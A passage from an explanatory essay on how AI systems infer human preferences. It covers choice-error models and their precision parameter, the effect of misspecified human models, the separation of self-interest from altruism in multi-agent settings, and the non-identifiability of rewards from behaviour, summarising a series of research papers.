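| 2 | 13 million to 1 for thrifty |

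The thrifty reward mispredicts 18 of the 20 choices but still beats the hurried reward at λ = 1. When λ is high, each mistake multiplies the likelihood by roughly exp(−λ × points lost), so the total points lost matter more than the number of mistakes. A hurried driver would have lost 20 points in total over two mistakes, while a thrifty driver would have lost only 9 over 18.

Averaging over λ fixes this. If the four values in the table are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor is about 7 to 1 in favor of the hurried reward. The app could also keep λ at 1 and let a minute be worth less than a point, since a quarter of a point per minute has the same effect as λ = 0.25. The problem arises when the prior fixes the size of the reward, or when one reward has to explain several kinds of feedback with different error rates.

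### Estimating the precision

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the choice of λ matters. Earlier researchers had often left λ out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or had picked one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it in a calibration phase, where the person gives feedback about a reward function the system already knows.

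In the simulations, the reward depended on the colours of the squares in a small grid. The system got 20 calibration responses, then five responses about an unknown reward. The feedback was either a demonstration of a good route, a choice between two routes, or a decision about when to stop a moving robot. When the simulated people made many mistakes, a system that estimated λ learned much better rewards than one that assumed λ = 1, and did about as well as one given the true value.

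Overestimating λ did more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed λ rises. If she never makes mistakes, her true reward has the highest likelihood at any λ, although at λ = 0 every other reward ties with it. Underestimating λ slows learning but doesn't make the system confident in the wrong reward.

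Estimating λ can also compensate for some errors that aren't random. It helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For that bias, the best λ varied a lot between reward functions, so a value estimated on one worked poorly for another. Even where estimating λ helped, a system that knew the exact bias often did much better.

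The precision λ also affects which questions a system should ask. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people made few mistakes, but comparisons were more informative when they made many. When comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations, a system that assumed λ = 1 for both chose worse questions, so underestimating λ isn't always safe.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating λ improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was small, however, and the calibration only works if people can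 faithfully pursue a reward someone else has given them, so it would be hard to calibrate a person's choices about her own life this way.

Later work has also questioned whether a person has a single λ, since someone learning a task makes fewer mistakes with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a system that watches such a person. In one of the paper's two settings, her behaviour approaches the logit rule over time. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring her reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

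### Temptation and false beliefs

Some mistakes follow a pattern that a logit model cannot describe with any value of λ. A person who smokes every day and wishes she could quit makes the same mistake each time, and the model would infer that she values smoking. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use this example to argue that a model can predict choices well and still misidentify what a person values.

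Their alternative adds two explanations to the logit rule: false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the utility of something d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $100 in 30 days is worth less than $110 in 31 days (3.2 against 3.4). So a person can plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when day 30 comes.

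In one example, Alice and Beth each walk through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice sets out for the café but passes a donut store on the way and goes in. If she wanted the café, she shouldn't have stopped, and if she wanted donuts, she should have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. A model that uses only the logit rule has to attribute her route to large random errors. A model that adds hyperbolic discounting can explain it as temptation, because she preferred the café from a distance and didn't foresee that she would want donuts once she was near them. Beth does foresee the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store.

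The model infers the person's utilities, beliefs, discounting and λ together. From three walks, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café, it inferred a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgments of human observers. In one experiment, 120 people saw signs that a walker liked the café, then rated explanations for walks like Alice's and Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. That is close to the model's 59%, but with only 50 people, 54% can't be reliably distinguished from an even split.

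A third experiment comes close to using Bayes factors. Seventy-one people saw one of the two walks without any background and wrote their own explanations. The researchers sorted these into categories and calculated the probability of the walk under each corresponding assumption, averaging over the other unknowns. The three leading explanations were the same for people and the model. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both, because temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. A wide prior on γ penalised the altruism model in the same way.

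Human observers are a questionable standard, since they could share the model's mistakes. Simulations avoid this problem because the true reward is known. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a system that modeled the bias correctly with one that always assumed a logit with λ = 10. Assuming the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than any of the biases did when they were modeled correctly. In one case, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further away. The logit system inferred that the further reward wasn't much better.

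### Reward or regret

Researchers can also compare rival models on real choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of how people choose between short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. The alternative is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible behaviour.

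Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because nothing bad has happened yet. The second has less regret, because the driver did the best she could and left the car in a much better position. The model based on summed rewards and the model based on regret both use a logit rule to turn the difference between the clips into a choice probability.

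To compare them, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards expressed as amounts of money, and asked which of two clips they preferred. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. They knew the reward function, so they only had to estimate its scale, which plays the role of λ. They fixed the reward and compared the rules that turn it into choices, whereas analysts of the experiments on giving usually fixed the error rule and compared utility functions.

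They scored each model on held-out choices by its average loss, the negative log probability of a choice. Lower is better.

| Model | Held-out loss | Typical probability of a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The difference per choice is small, but it adds up to about 90 log points over the whole dataset. Since each model has one free parameter, a Bayes factor would very probably favour the regret model too. But neither model predicts individual choices well, and the total treats each person's 40 or so choices as independent.

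When Knox and colleagues learned a reward function from small batches of the choices, the regret model also produced a nearly optimal delivery route more often. With large batches, both models did so every time. But the regret model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

The regret model and the model based on the sum of rewards differ partly in what choices can reveal under each. If a van loses a point for each step, the best plan is to reach the destination quickly. If it gains a point for each step, the best plan may be never to arrive. This change adds the same amount to the total reward of any two clips of equal length, so the model based on the sum of rewards predicts the same choices in both cases. The regret model predicts different choices because the best plan has changed. The two models make the same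 predictions for two complete replies to the same prompt when nothing follows them, so developers of chatbots can learn little from this result about how to model such comparisons.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make people's choices fit a preference model. It compares models based on regret, on the sum of rewards, and on the change in expected reward. In one experiment, people whom the researchers had influenced towards a model made the choices it predicts in the absence of error more often than a control group did. The best model of human choice may therefore depend on what people are shown or taught beforehand, much as the estimates of β and κ depended on whether an option was called "sell".

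Researchers in this field seem to rarely use Bayes factors to compare models of human error. Knox and colleagues use held-out prediction. The 2025 study reports accuracy and the average log probability of the choices at different values of λ. Ghosal and colleagues measure how much reward the person loses when a system acts on what it inferred. This loss is the most relevant measure for an AI system, but researchers can calculate it only when they already know the true reward.

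### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, and even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for any assumed model and any data from a task with continuous actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts but have a true reward very far from the inferred one.

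In one example, a hypothetical person chooses a single action, a number between 0 and 1. She follows the logit rule, except that if her reward parameter is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely to pick a value in a tiny interval. If the interval is small enough, this exception hardly changes her overall behaviour. But if the one observed action falls inside it, that action is overwhelming evidence that her parameter is below 0.001, and a system that assumes the plain logit rule will miss this.

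Hong and colleagues consider such people unrealistic because their quirks occur exactly where the data happen to be, so they add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising the reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the assumed and true behaviour, so a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

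The guarantee can be very loose. For people who care too little about the future, Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the divergence itself. Suppose there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, and the person values a reward one step later at 98% of an immediate one, while in the model the figure is 99%. The limit is then 400, larger than any divergence that could occur in such a task.

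Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the system had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model that assumed near-perfect piloting and gradually mixed in a copy of the human behaviour. As they did, the error in the inferred location shrank steadily. In practice, though, improving a model may fix one bias and leave another, so the error may not shrink as steadily.

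In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) instead ask which wrong models still lead to an equivalent reward, such as one that ranks all possible behaviours in the same order. Their framework helps explain when a wrong λ is harmful. With unlimited data and no restriction on the size of the reward, a system that assumes the wrong λ gets only the scale of the reward wrong, so it still ranks behaviours correctly. By contrast, Ghosal and colleagues' system had only five responses and a fixed set of 1,000 candidate rewards.

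In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank behaviours in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that ignores differences that don't affect the ranking and is zero only when the rankings agree. With this measure, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

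The objection has less force for Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter is a physical location, so a small error puts the estimated location only slightly off. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every small departure from the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues tested a few biases that people plausibly have. Reward inference could work well for most of those biases and still fail badly for one that nobody has thought to test.

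## How AI systems separate self-interest from concern for others

A system with a correct model of human error can still misread people if it assumes that everyone acts only for themselves. Suppose Ana often leaves her own work to help a colleague, Ben, with his reports, only because she wants him to do well. A system that assumes she is selfish will infer that she enjoys preparing reports. It may then assign her more of them, or predict that she will keep preparing them after Ben has left.

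Ana's utility from helping, compared with doing her own work, is h + γb, where h is how much more she enjoys the task itself, b is what the colleague gains, and γ is the weight she puts on that gain. If λ is 1 and she helps Ben 73% of the time, h + γb must be 1, but many combinations of h and γb add up to 1. A second colleague, Chloe, gains more from the same help.

| Explanation | Helps Ben, who gains 2 | Helps Chloe, who gains 6 |
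| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish and enjoys the task (h = 1, γ = 0) | 73% | 73% |
| Concerned and neutral about the task (h = 0, γ = 0.5) | 73% | 95% |
| Very concerned and dislikes the task (h = −1, γ = 1) | 73% | 99% |

The system can tell the explanations apart by watching Ana with Chloe, but only because Chloe gains a different amount than Ben does. It also has to find out how much each colleague gains, usually from Ben's and Chloe's own behavior, which may partly reflect a wish to help other people.

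### Rewards that include other people's rewards

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop this idea into a general method. In the notation used here, the full reward of person i is:

R_i = r_i + γ_i × (average of r over the other people in the group)

The intrinsic reward, r, is what a person would pursue if she cared about nobody else. At γ = 1 she cares as much about the others' average reward as about her own, and at γ = −1 she wants to harm them as much as she wants to benefit herself. If everyone has γ = −1, the full rewards add up to zero, as in chess. If everyone in a group of n people has γ = n − 1, they all have the same full reward and form a perfect team.

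The average contains the others' intrinsic rewards rather than their full rewards, so Ana cares about what Ben wants for himself but not about any pleasure he takes in her success. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that people know one another's intrinsic rewards, which is reasonable for colleagues but not for strangers. Each person has the same γ towards everyone, so the model cannot represent a chef who is kind to a friend and hostile to a rival.

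The theory assumes that everyone follows the logit rule, given how the others behave. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. The theory also relies on each set of rewards having only one such equilibrium, which isn't true in general. For example, if two people each get a point for choosing the same side and nothing otherwise, there are three equilibria when λ is above 2.

### Why one group isn't enough

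Even a system that knows everyone's γ can't recover their intrinsic rewards from one group. Suppose a chef gets a bonus whenever the soup pot becomes full and has to pay it back, adjusted for the delay, when the pot is emptied. Her best plan is the same with or without the bonus, so her behaviour can't show whether she likes filling the pot. In general, the following change to her rewards has no effect on what she does:

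change in reward = d × (expected bonus value of the next state) − (bonus value of the current state)

Each state of the kitchen can have any bonus value, and d, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards.

The next state depends partly on her partner, so a change that cancels out with a partner who empties the pot at once won't cancel out with one who leaves it full. If she behaves as though she likes filling the pot with only one of these partners, the system can rule that reward out.

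This works only if the two groups behave differently enough. For a game with S states, Villin and Dimitrakakis require a matrix built from each group's probabilities of moving between states to have rank 2S − 1, one short of the maximum. Roughly, the only adjustment that then fits both groups is adding the same constant everywhere.

If everyone appears in two groups and each person's pair of groups meets the condition, their behaviour determines every γ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Not knowing γ initially therefore adds no ambiguity. If the system overestimated Ana's γ, it would have to compensate by changing her intrinsic reward or her partners', and a change that fit the behaviour in one group would not fit it in another. Three people working in pairs are enough. For larger groups, one extra person is enough to form three groups in which everyone appears at least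 twice.

The proof assumes that the system knows λ and exactly how often each person takes each action in each state. Villin and Dimitrakakis concede that the rank condition is hard to check with imperfect data, and that an analyst can't freely choose people who satisfy it. In practice, they recommend using whatever groups are available and representing the remaining uncertainty with Bayesian inference.

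### Two Bayesian methods

The first method, the direct reward posterior, extends the Bayesian reward inference of the previous section to several people. For each candidate set of intrinsic rewards and altruism weights, it computes the equilibrium and then the probability of the observed actions under that equilibrium. This is slow because the equilibrium must be recomputed for every candidate.

The second method, the policy-oriented reward posterior, avoids computing equilibria. The computer first estimates how each group behaves, meaning how often each member takes each action in each state, without asking why. It then scores candidate rewards by how close that behaviour is to being optimal:

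p(rewards | behaviour) is proportional to p(rewards) × exp(−c × gap)

The constant c sets how strictly the analyst expects people to pursue their rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis try two definitions of the gap. The first is the most that any member could gain by switching to her best response. The second is the largest distance between any member's behaviour and a logit response to the others. The second takes much less computation because it needs only the value of each action under the group's current behaviour.

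The policy-oriented method is only partly free of assumptions about how people make mistakes, though the paper presents it as free of them. The gap that takes less computation is zero when everyone follows the logit rule exactly, so the method tolerates departures from the rule but still measures them against it. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

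### Random games and a kitchen

The first test of the methods used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four simulated people could form four different groups of three. Each method received 200 records of play, either all from one group or divided among the four. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

| Method | Error in γ, four groups | Error in γ, one group |
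| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-oriented, logit gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL (an earlier method) | | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL (an earlier method) | | 3.313 |

With the logit gap, spreading the same amount of data over four groups cut the error in γ to about a fifteenth of its one-group value. The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only what behaviour alone can determine, because a prior can still favour the right rewards among those that fit equally well. The direct method was less reliable in four-player games, where it got worse as the data increased.

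The errors are squared, so they look smaller than they are. If both the true weights and the random guesses ranged from −5 to 5, the limits the methods used, an error of 0.024 means estimates of γ were typically off by about 0.6. An error of that size is small on a scale ten units wide, but too large to reliably distinguish a selfish person from someone who values a stranger's dollar at 50 cents.

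The second test used a small kitchen with 3,420 states, based on the video game Overcooked. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs to cook and deliver tomato soup. One had an intrinsic reward for delivering, one for cooking and one for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with γ between −0.25 and 0, so they sometimes blocked each other's way to the pot.

After inferring the rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner. The partner pursued the replaced chef's inferred intrinsic reward plus the remaining chef's inferred intrinsic reward multiplied by a chosen weight between −8 and 8. They then compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards.

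| Method | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy-oriented, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented, one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the observed behaviour | | 0.548 |

With data from three pairs, the method produced partners at every level of altruism, although none of the chefs in that data were altruistic. With MAMQL, raising the partner's weight on the remaining chef didn't help that chef and sometimes made her worse off, because a partner with the wrong idea of what she wants can harm her more as that weight increases.

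The estimates of γ in the kitchen are weak evidence for the method. The best method's error was 0.008, but if random guesses again ranged from −5 to 5, treating every chef as perfectly selfish would have given an error of about 0.003. The evidence for the method is therefore how accurately it estimated what the chefs wanted for themselves. The AI partner used those estimates.

All the behaviour in both tests came from simulated people who followed the logit rule exactly. The earlier methods were given the true λ but could not learn from several groups, so only the one-group results allow a fair comparison. The preprint of *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) includes tests of the priors. When the prior on intrinsic rewards was nearly uniform, estimates of those rewards were no better than guessing. A prior that was too narrow also caused problems. The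 estimates were more robust to the prior on λ, though the algorithms draw λ from that prior at every step instead of learning it from the behaviour. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to the choice of settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards.

### Estimating a weight or choosing a model

Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate γ as a continuous quantity, while Bland's comparison estimates the probability that γ is exactly zero. An AI partner rarely needs that probability, because a tiny γ hardly changes how it should behave. A continuous estimate also covers both spite and altruism without a separate model for each.

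An analyst can compute a Bayes factor from the estimate with the Savage–Dickey ratio. Suppose the prior on γ is uniform from −5 to 5 and the posterior is roughly normal, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The posterior density at zero is about 2 and the prior density is 0.1, so the Bayes factor favours selfishness by 20 to 1. With a prior from −1 to 1, the same data would favour it by only 4 to 1, so the width of the prior matters here, as it did for the ten choices.

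The shortcut is harder to justify for the policy-oriented method because the analyst chooses c. Doubling c doubles the penalty for every gap, so the same behaviour looks like much stronger evidence.

Estimating γ also can't show whether a single weight is the right formula. A chef who helps only partners doing worse than she is has different weights when ahead and behind, and the estimated γ would fall somewhere between them. To check for this, an analyst would have to fit an inequality-averse model as well and compare the two models.

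### How people and driving systems do it

People make similar inferences without any training. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed participants 47 choices and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked an item, X. Someone who picks candy X over four other candies offered singly probably likes X, while someone who picks X and three other candies over one candy may just want more candy.

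A logit model gives the same answer. Suppose λ is 1, every other candy is worth 1, and X is worth either 1 or 3. In the first choice, the probability of picking X is 0.20 if X is worth 1 and 0.65 if it is worth 3, so the choice favours a strong liking by about 3 to 1. In the second, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, so the choice is almost no evidence either way. Participants' rankings agreed with the predictions of a similar model. In another experiment, participants didn't expect choosers to maximise their utility perfectly, so people seem to use an error rule too.

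These preferences were for items, not for what other people receive. Later work applies the same reasoning to social problems. In *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, for example, a learner infers what other people want before deciding whose behaviour to copy.

Engineers began estimating concern for others in traffic some years ago. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses a person's weights on two rewards as an angle, θ:

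U = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward

For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing by cos θ gives linear altruism with γ = tan θ. A selfish driver is at 0°, one who values both rewards equally is at 45° (γ = 1), and a competitive driver is at −45° (γ = −1).

When a self-driving car has to turn left across traffic, it predicts what an oncoming driver would do at various social value orientation angles, which measure how much weight she gives to others' interests relative to her own. It then compares these predictions with what she is doing. If she brakes earlier than a selfish driver would, a higher angle becomes more likely, and the car can predict that she will yield.

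Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges recorded on a US highway. Compared with a model that ignored interaction between drivers, a model of selfish drivers who respond to one another had 5% less squared error in its predicted positions. The reduction was 18% with the best fixed angle and 25% with an angle updated during the merge. The improvement doesn't prove that the angle measures altruism, since an updated estimate can absorb other things the model leaves out. The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. But a driver whose lane is ending has a more urgent reason to move over, and she will look competitive if the model understates that urgency.

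*SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticises the single angle for combining different motives. A reckless driver who cares little about anyone's safety, including her own, can get the same angle as a purely selfish one, because the angle records only the ratio of the two weights. It also argues that drivers can't usually see where others are going, so they can be considerate only about things they can infer, such as others' safety and comfort. This is a problem for any model that assumes people know one another's rewards.

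Later research still uses the angle but mostly updates it faster. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, infer it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and feed it to a neural network that predicts where each car will go. They report better predictions than earlier methods on two sets of highway recordings, and say that predictions got worse when they removed the updating. Their likelihood has no separate precision parameter, so the method may mistake an erratic driver for one with a different attitude to others. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) calculates the angle in real time from the speeds of pedestrians and vehicles, so someone who slows down for her own reasons could look considerate.

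### Language models as observers and as subjects

A language model can also infer preferences and write them down in words. In *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), a GPT-4 assistant watched simulated users play the ultimatum game. The users followed a hidden instruction, such as to make selfish offers. After each round of games, the assistant revised a written policy for its own offers. Its offers usually matched the users' closely after one revision. When 80% of the users were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the simulations ended with a selfish policy.

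The policies didn't carry over well to new situations. When an assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars made offers of medicine, those offers depended heavily on its starting assumption, which the researchers had set to altruistic. It also learned more slowly when altruistic users were rude. The task was otherwise easy, since the users made no random errors and offered either nothing or everything. GPT-4 is an old model, so current models may not fail with medicine in the same way. But the experiment illustrates why behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another, since a real person might well be selfish with money and generous with medicine.

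Researchers also fit models of human trade-offs to language models themselves. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker picks one of eight descriptions by a logit rule, with this utility:

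U = w₁ × information + w₂ × the listener's feelings + w₃ × the impression the speaker gives

The information term is higher when the listener is more likely to infer the true rating. The feelings term is the rating the listener would infer, so flattery raises it. The last term rewards a speaker for seeming to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. In an earlier experiment, people trying to be both honest and kind often chose indirect descriptions, such as "not amazing" for the one-star cake.

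Murthy and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate the weights and λ for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on feelings. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the weights in the expected direction, but more than they did in people. The fitted weights therefore describe how a model behaves under particular instructions, and may not reflect anything stable.

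They also tracked smaller open models through training on human or synthetic feedback. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method.

The average squared error in predicting responses not used for fitting was 0.03 with the fitted parameters and 0.06 with random ones. This shows that the parameters carry information, but not that the three-part utility is right. Showing that would require comparing it with a rival, such as a utility without the impression term.

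In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between outcomes in the world and fitted a Thurstonian random-utility model to the choices. They found that a single utility function fit the choices of larger language models more closely.

### Whether an assistant should serve spite and altruism

If a system can separate a person's intrinsic reward from her γ, its designer has to decide whether the system should serve both. Leaving out altruism seems wrong for an assistant that acts for one person. If the woman in the laboratory is mildly generous, an assistant that served only her self-regarding preferences would take the $10 every time, acting more selfishly on her behalf than she would herself.

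In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should ignore preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but still count the same person's other preferences in full. He reasoned that utilitarians help people out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help him hurt another.

In the same year, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised an objection that applies to kind preferences too. If a system adds up everyone's full utilities, people with many friends count more than once. Suppose nine friends each put a weight of 0.5 on Ana's reward, and nobody cares about Ben. Ana's reward then has a total weight of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and Ben's has a weight of 1, so the system would favour Ana even if Ben would gain five times as much. If Ben also had three enemies who each put a weight of −0.5 on his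 reward, its total weight would be −0.5, and the system would make him worse off even if nobody else's reward increased.

Harsanyi's original rule prevents the system from harming Ben but does nothing about Ana's advantage. Harsanyi later excluded all preferences about other people's lives. Villin and Dimitrakakis's AI partner similarly counts what the other chef wants for herself but not her spite.

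One reply is that concern for others can be part of a person's own welfare. A mother is better off when her child recovers from an illness, so her relief is a second benefit, not the child's benefit counted twice. That seems right, but γ measures how much she would give up for the child, which may be far more than her relief is worth to her. Double counting also isn't a problem for an assistant that serves only one person, because it doesn't add up different people's utilities. If Ana's nine friends each tell their own assistants to send her a gift, they are being generous with their own money.

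A harder objection is that it isn't clear which preferences are antisocial. Fehr and Schmidt's α can represent envy, which Harsanyi would exclude, or a dislike of unfair treatment, which he presumably wouldn't. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell discusses Harsanyi's proposal for AI and points out that pride also depends on comparisons with others, so excluding all preferences based on such comparisons could remove much of what people care about.

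Excluding α would also weaken people in negotiations. In an ultimatum game over $10, a person with α = 0.5 rejects any offer below $2.50. An assistant bargaining for her that ignored her α would accept one cent, and anyone who knew this would offer only that. Her willingness to reject low offers protects her, even though rejecting one looks like spite.

Any such rule also depends on correct inference. If a chef blocks the pot to annoy his partner, a system that assumes he is selfish will infer that he likes standing there. Setting his γ to zero then changes nothing, because the system has recorded his spite as part of his intrinsic reward, so an assistant working for him would keep blocking the pot.

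## Why choices alone cannot settle what people value

Watching that chef with other partners could eventually show whether he is spiteful or just likes standing by the pot. But some rival explanations imply the same choices in every situation, so observing more choices cannot tell them apart.

In the simplest example, two models with opposite utilities predict the same choices. Under the logit rule, the probability that the woman in the laboratory takes option A over option B depends only on λ(U_A − U_B), where λ is her precision and U is her utility. Changing U to −U and λ from 1 to −1 leaves this product the same. A woman who values x + 0.25y and usually takes the option she values more therefore has the same choice probabilities as one who values −x − 0.25y and usually takes the option she values less. Both models give her first three choices a likelihood of 0.48, and they would also give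 equal likelihoods to any other choices.

If the two models also have matching priors on their parameters, their marginal likelihoods are equal and the Bayes factor is 1, whatever the data. An analyst who initially gives the reversed model a probability of 1 in 1,000 will still give it 1 in 1,000 after seeing a million choices. The earlier confusion between a careless selfish person and a careful altruist was less serious, because one extra question could resolve it.

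In practice, analysts rule out the reversed model with sensible assumptions that they make before seeing any data. Bland's prior is on the logarithm of λ, so λ can't be negative. An analyst could instead allow either sign and fix the weight on the woman's own payoff at 1. The analyst could then infer from her choices that λ is positive, but only because fixing that weight assumes that she likes money.

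Assumptions about how people make choices affect how researchers describe them. Stanley and colleagues interpreted a negative weight on a student's own payoff as masochism or self-sacrifice. If every sign in the utility function is reversed, the same choices fit students who wanted points but reliably picked the option they valued less.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a method

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. The logit rule with a particular λ is one such planner. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume he already knows what she would do in every situation.

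Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns rewards into choices. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and simply produce the choices the person made. A person's choices therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the observer restricts the planners. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the choices given a reward function is an average over possible planners, and the observer can't calculate it without a prior on them.

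Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the reward and does what she does | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
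| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do everything she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

Any explanation that fits her behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the table add only a few lines of code to a program that reproduces her behaviour. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so every reasonable explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple, and the woman with λ = −1 is a special case of this.

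Armstrong and Mindermann then argue, without proving it, that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They call an explanation reasonable if it is compatible with how people judge one another's rationality. Such an explanation has to include detailed facts about human biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to settle questions about what counts as rational, on which people disagree or even change their own minds.

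This last step matters less than it might seem, because even if the reasonable explanation were simple, it would only be about as simple as the absurd ones and its own opposite.

### The premises behind the result

The argument depends mainly on two premises, that the observer has only behaviour to go on and that he allows every possible planner. The result about simplicity also requires a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is the single character 0.

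Explanations that are "about equally simple" can still differ in prior probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code, so one that is ten bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less probable. If reversing the signs took ten bits, the prior would favour the original quite strongly. But the number of bits depends on the choice of programming language, and that choice has nothing to do with the woman.

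Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their result still holds, with some adjustments, if the measure also counts how long the program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three explanations in the table but not the reversed explanation, because changing a sign hardly affects the complexity of the planner or the reward.

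A tie like this would be harmless in physics, but it matters when the models describe preferences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a companion post to the paper, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No data will change the theories' relative probability, but engineers could use either. In contrast, an assistant that maximised x + 0.25y would earn the woman money, while one that maximised −x − 0.25y would leave her and the stranger with nothing if it could.

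A reader's comment under the post gives a less artificial example. An AI system might infer that people want less coffee than they drink, and that drinking it is a mistake. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people want heroin, because they would seek it out after trying it, and that they are mistaken to avoid it.

### What the replies have to assume

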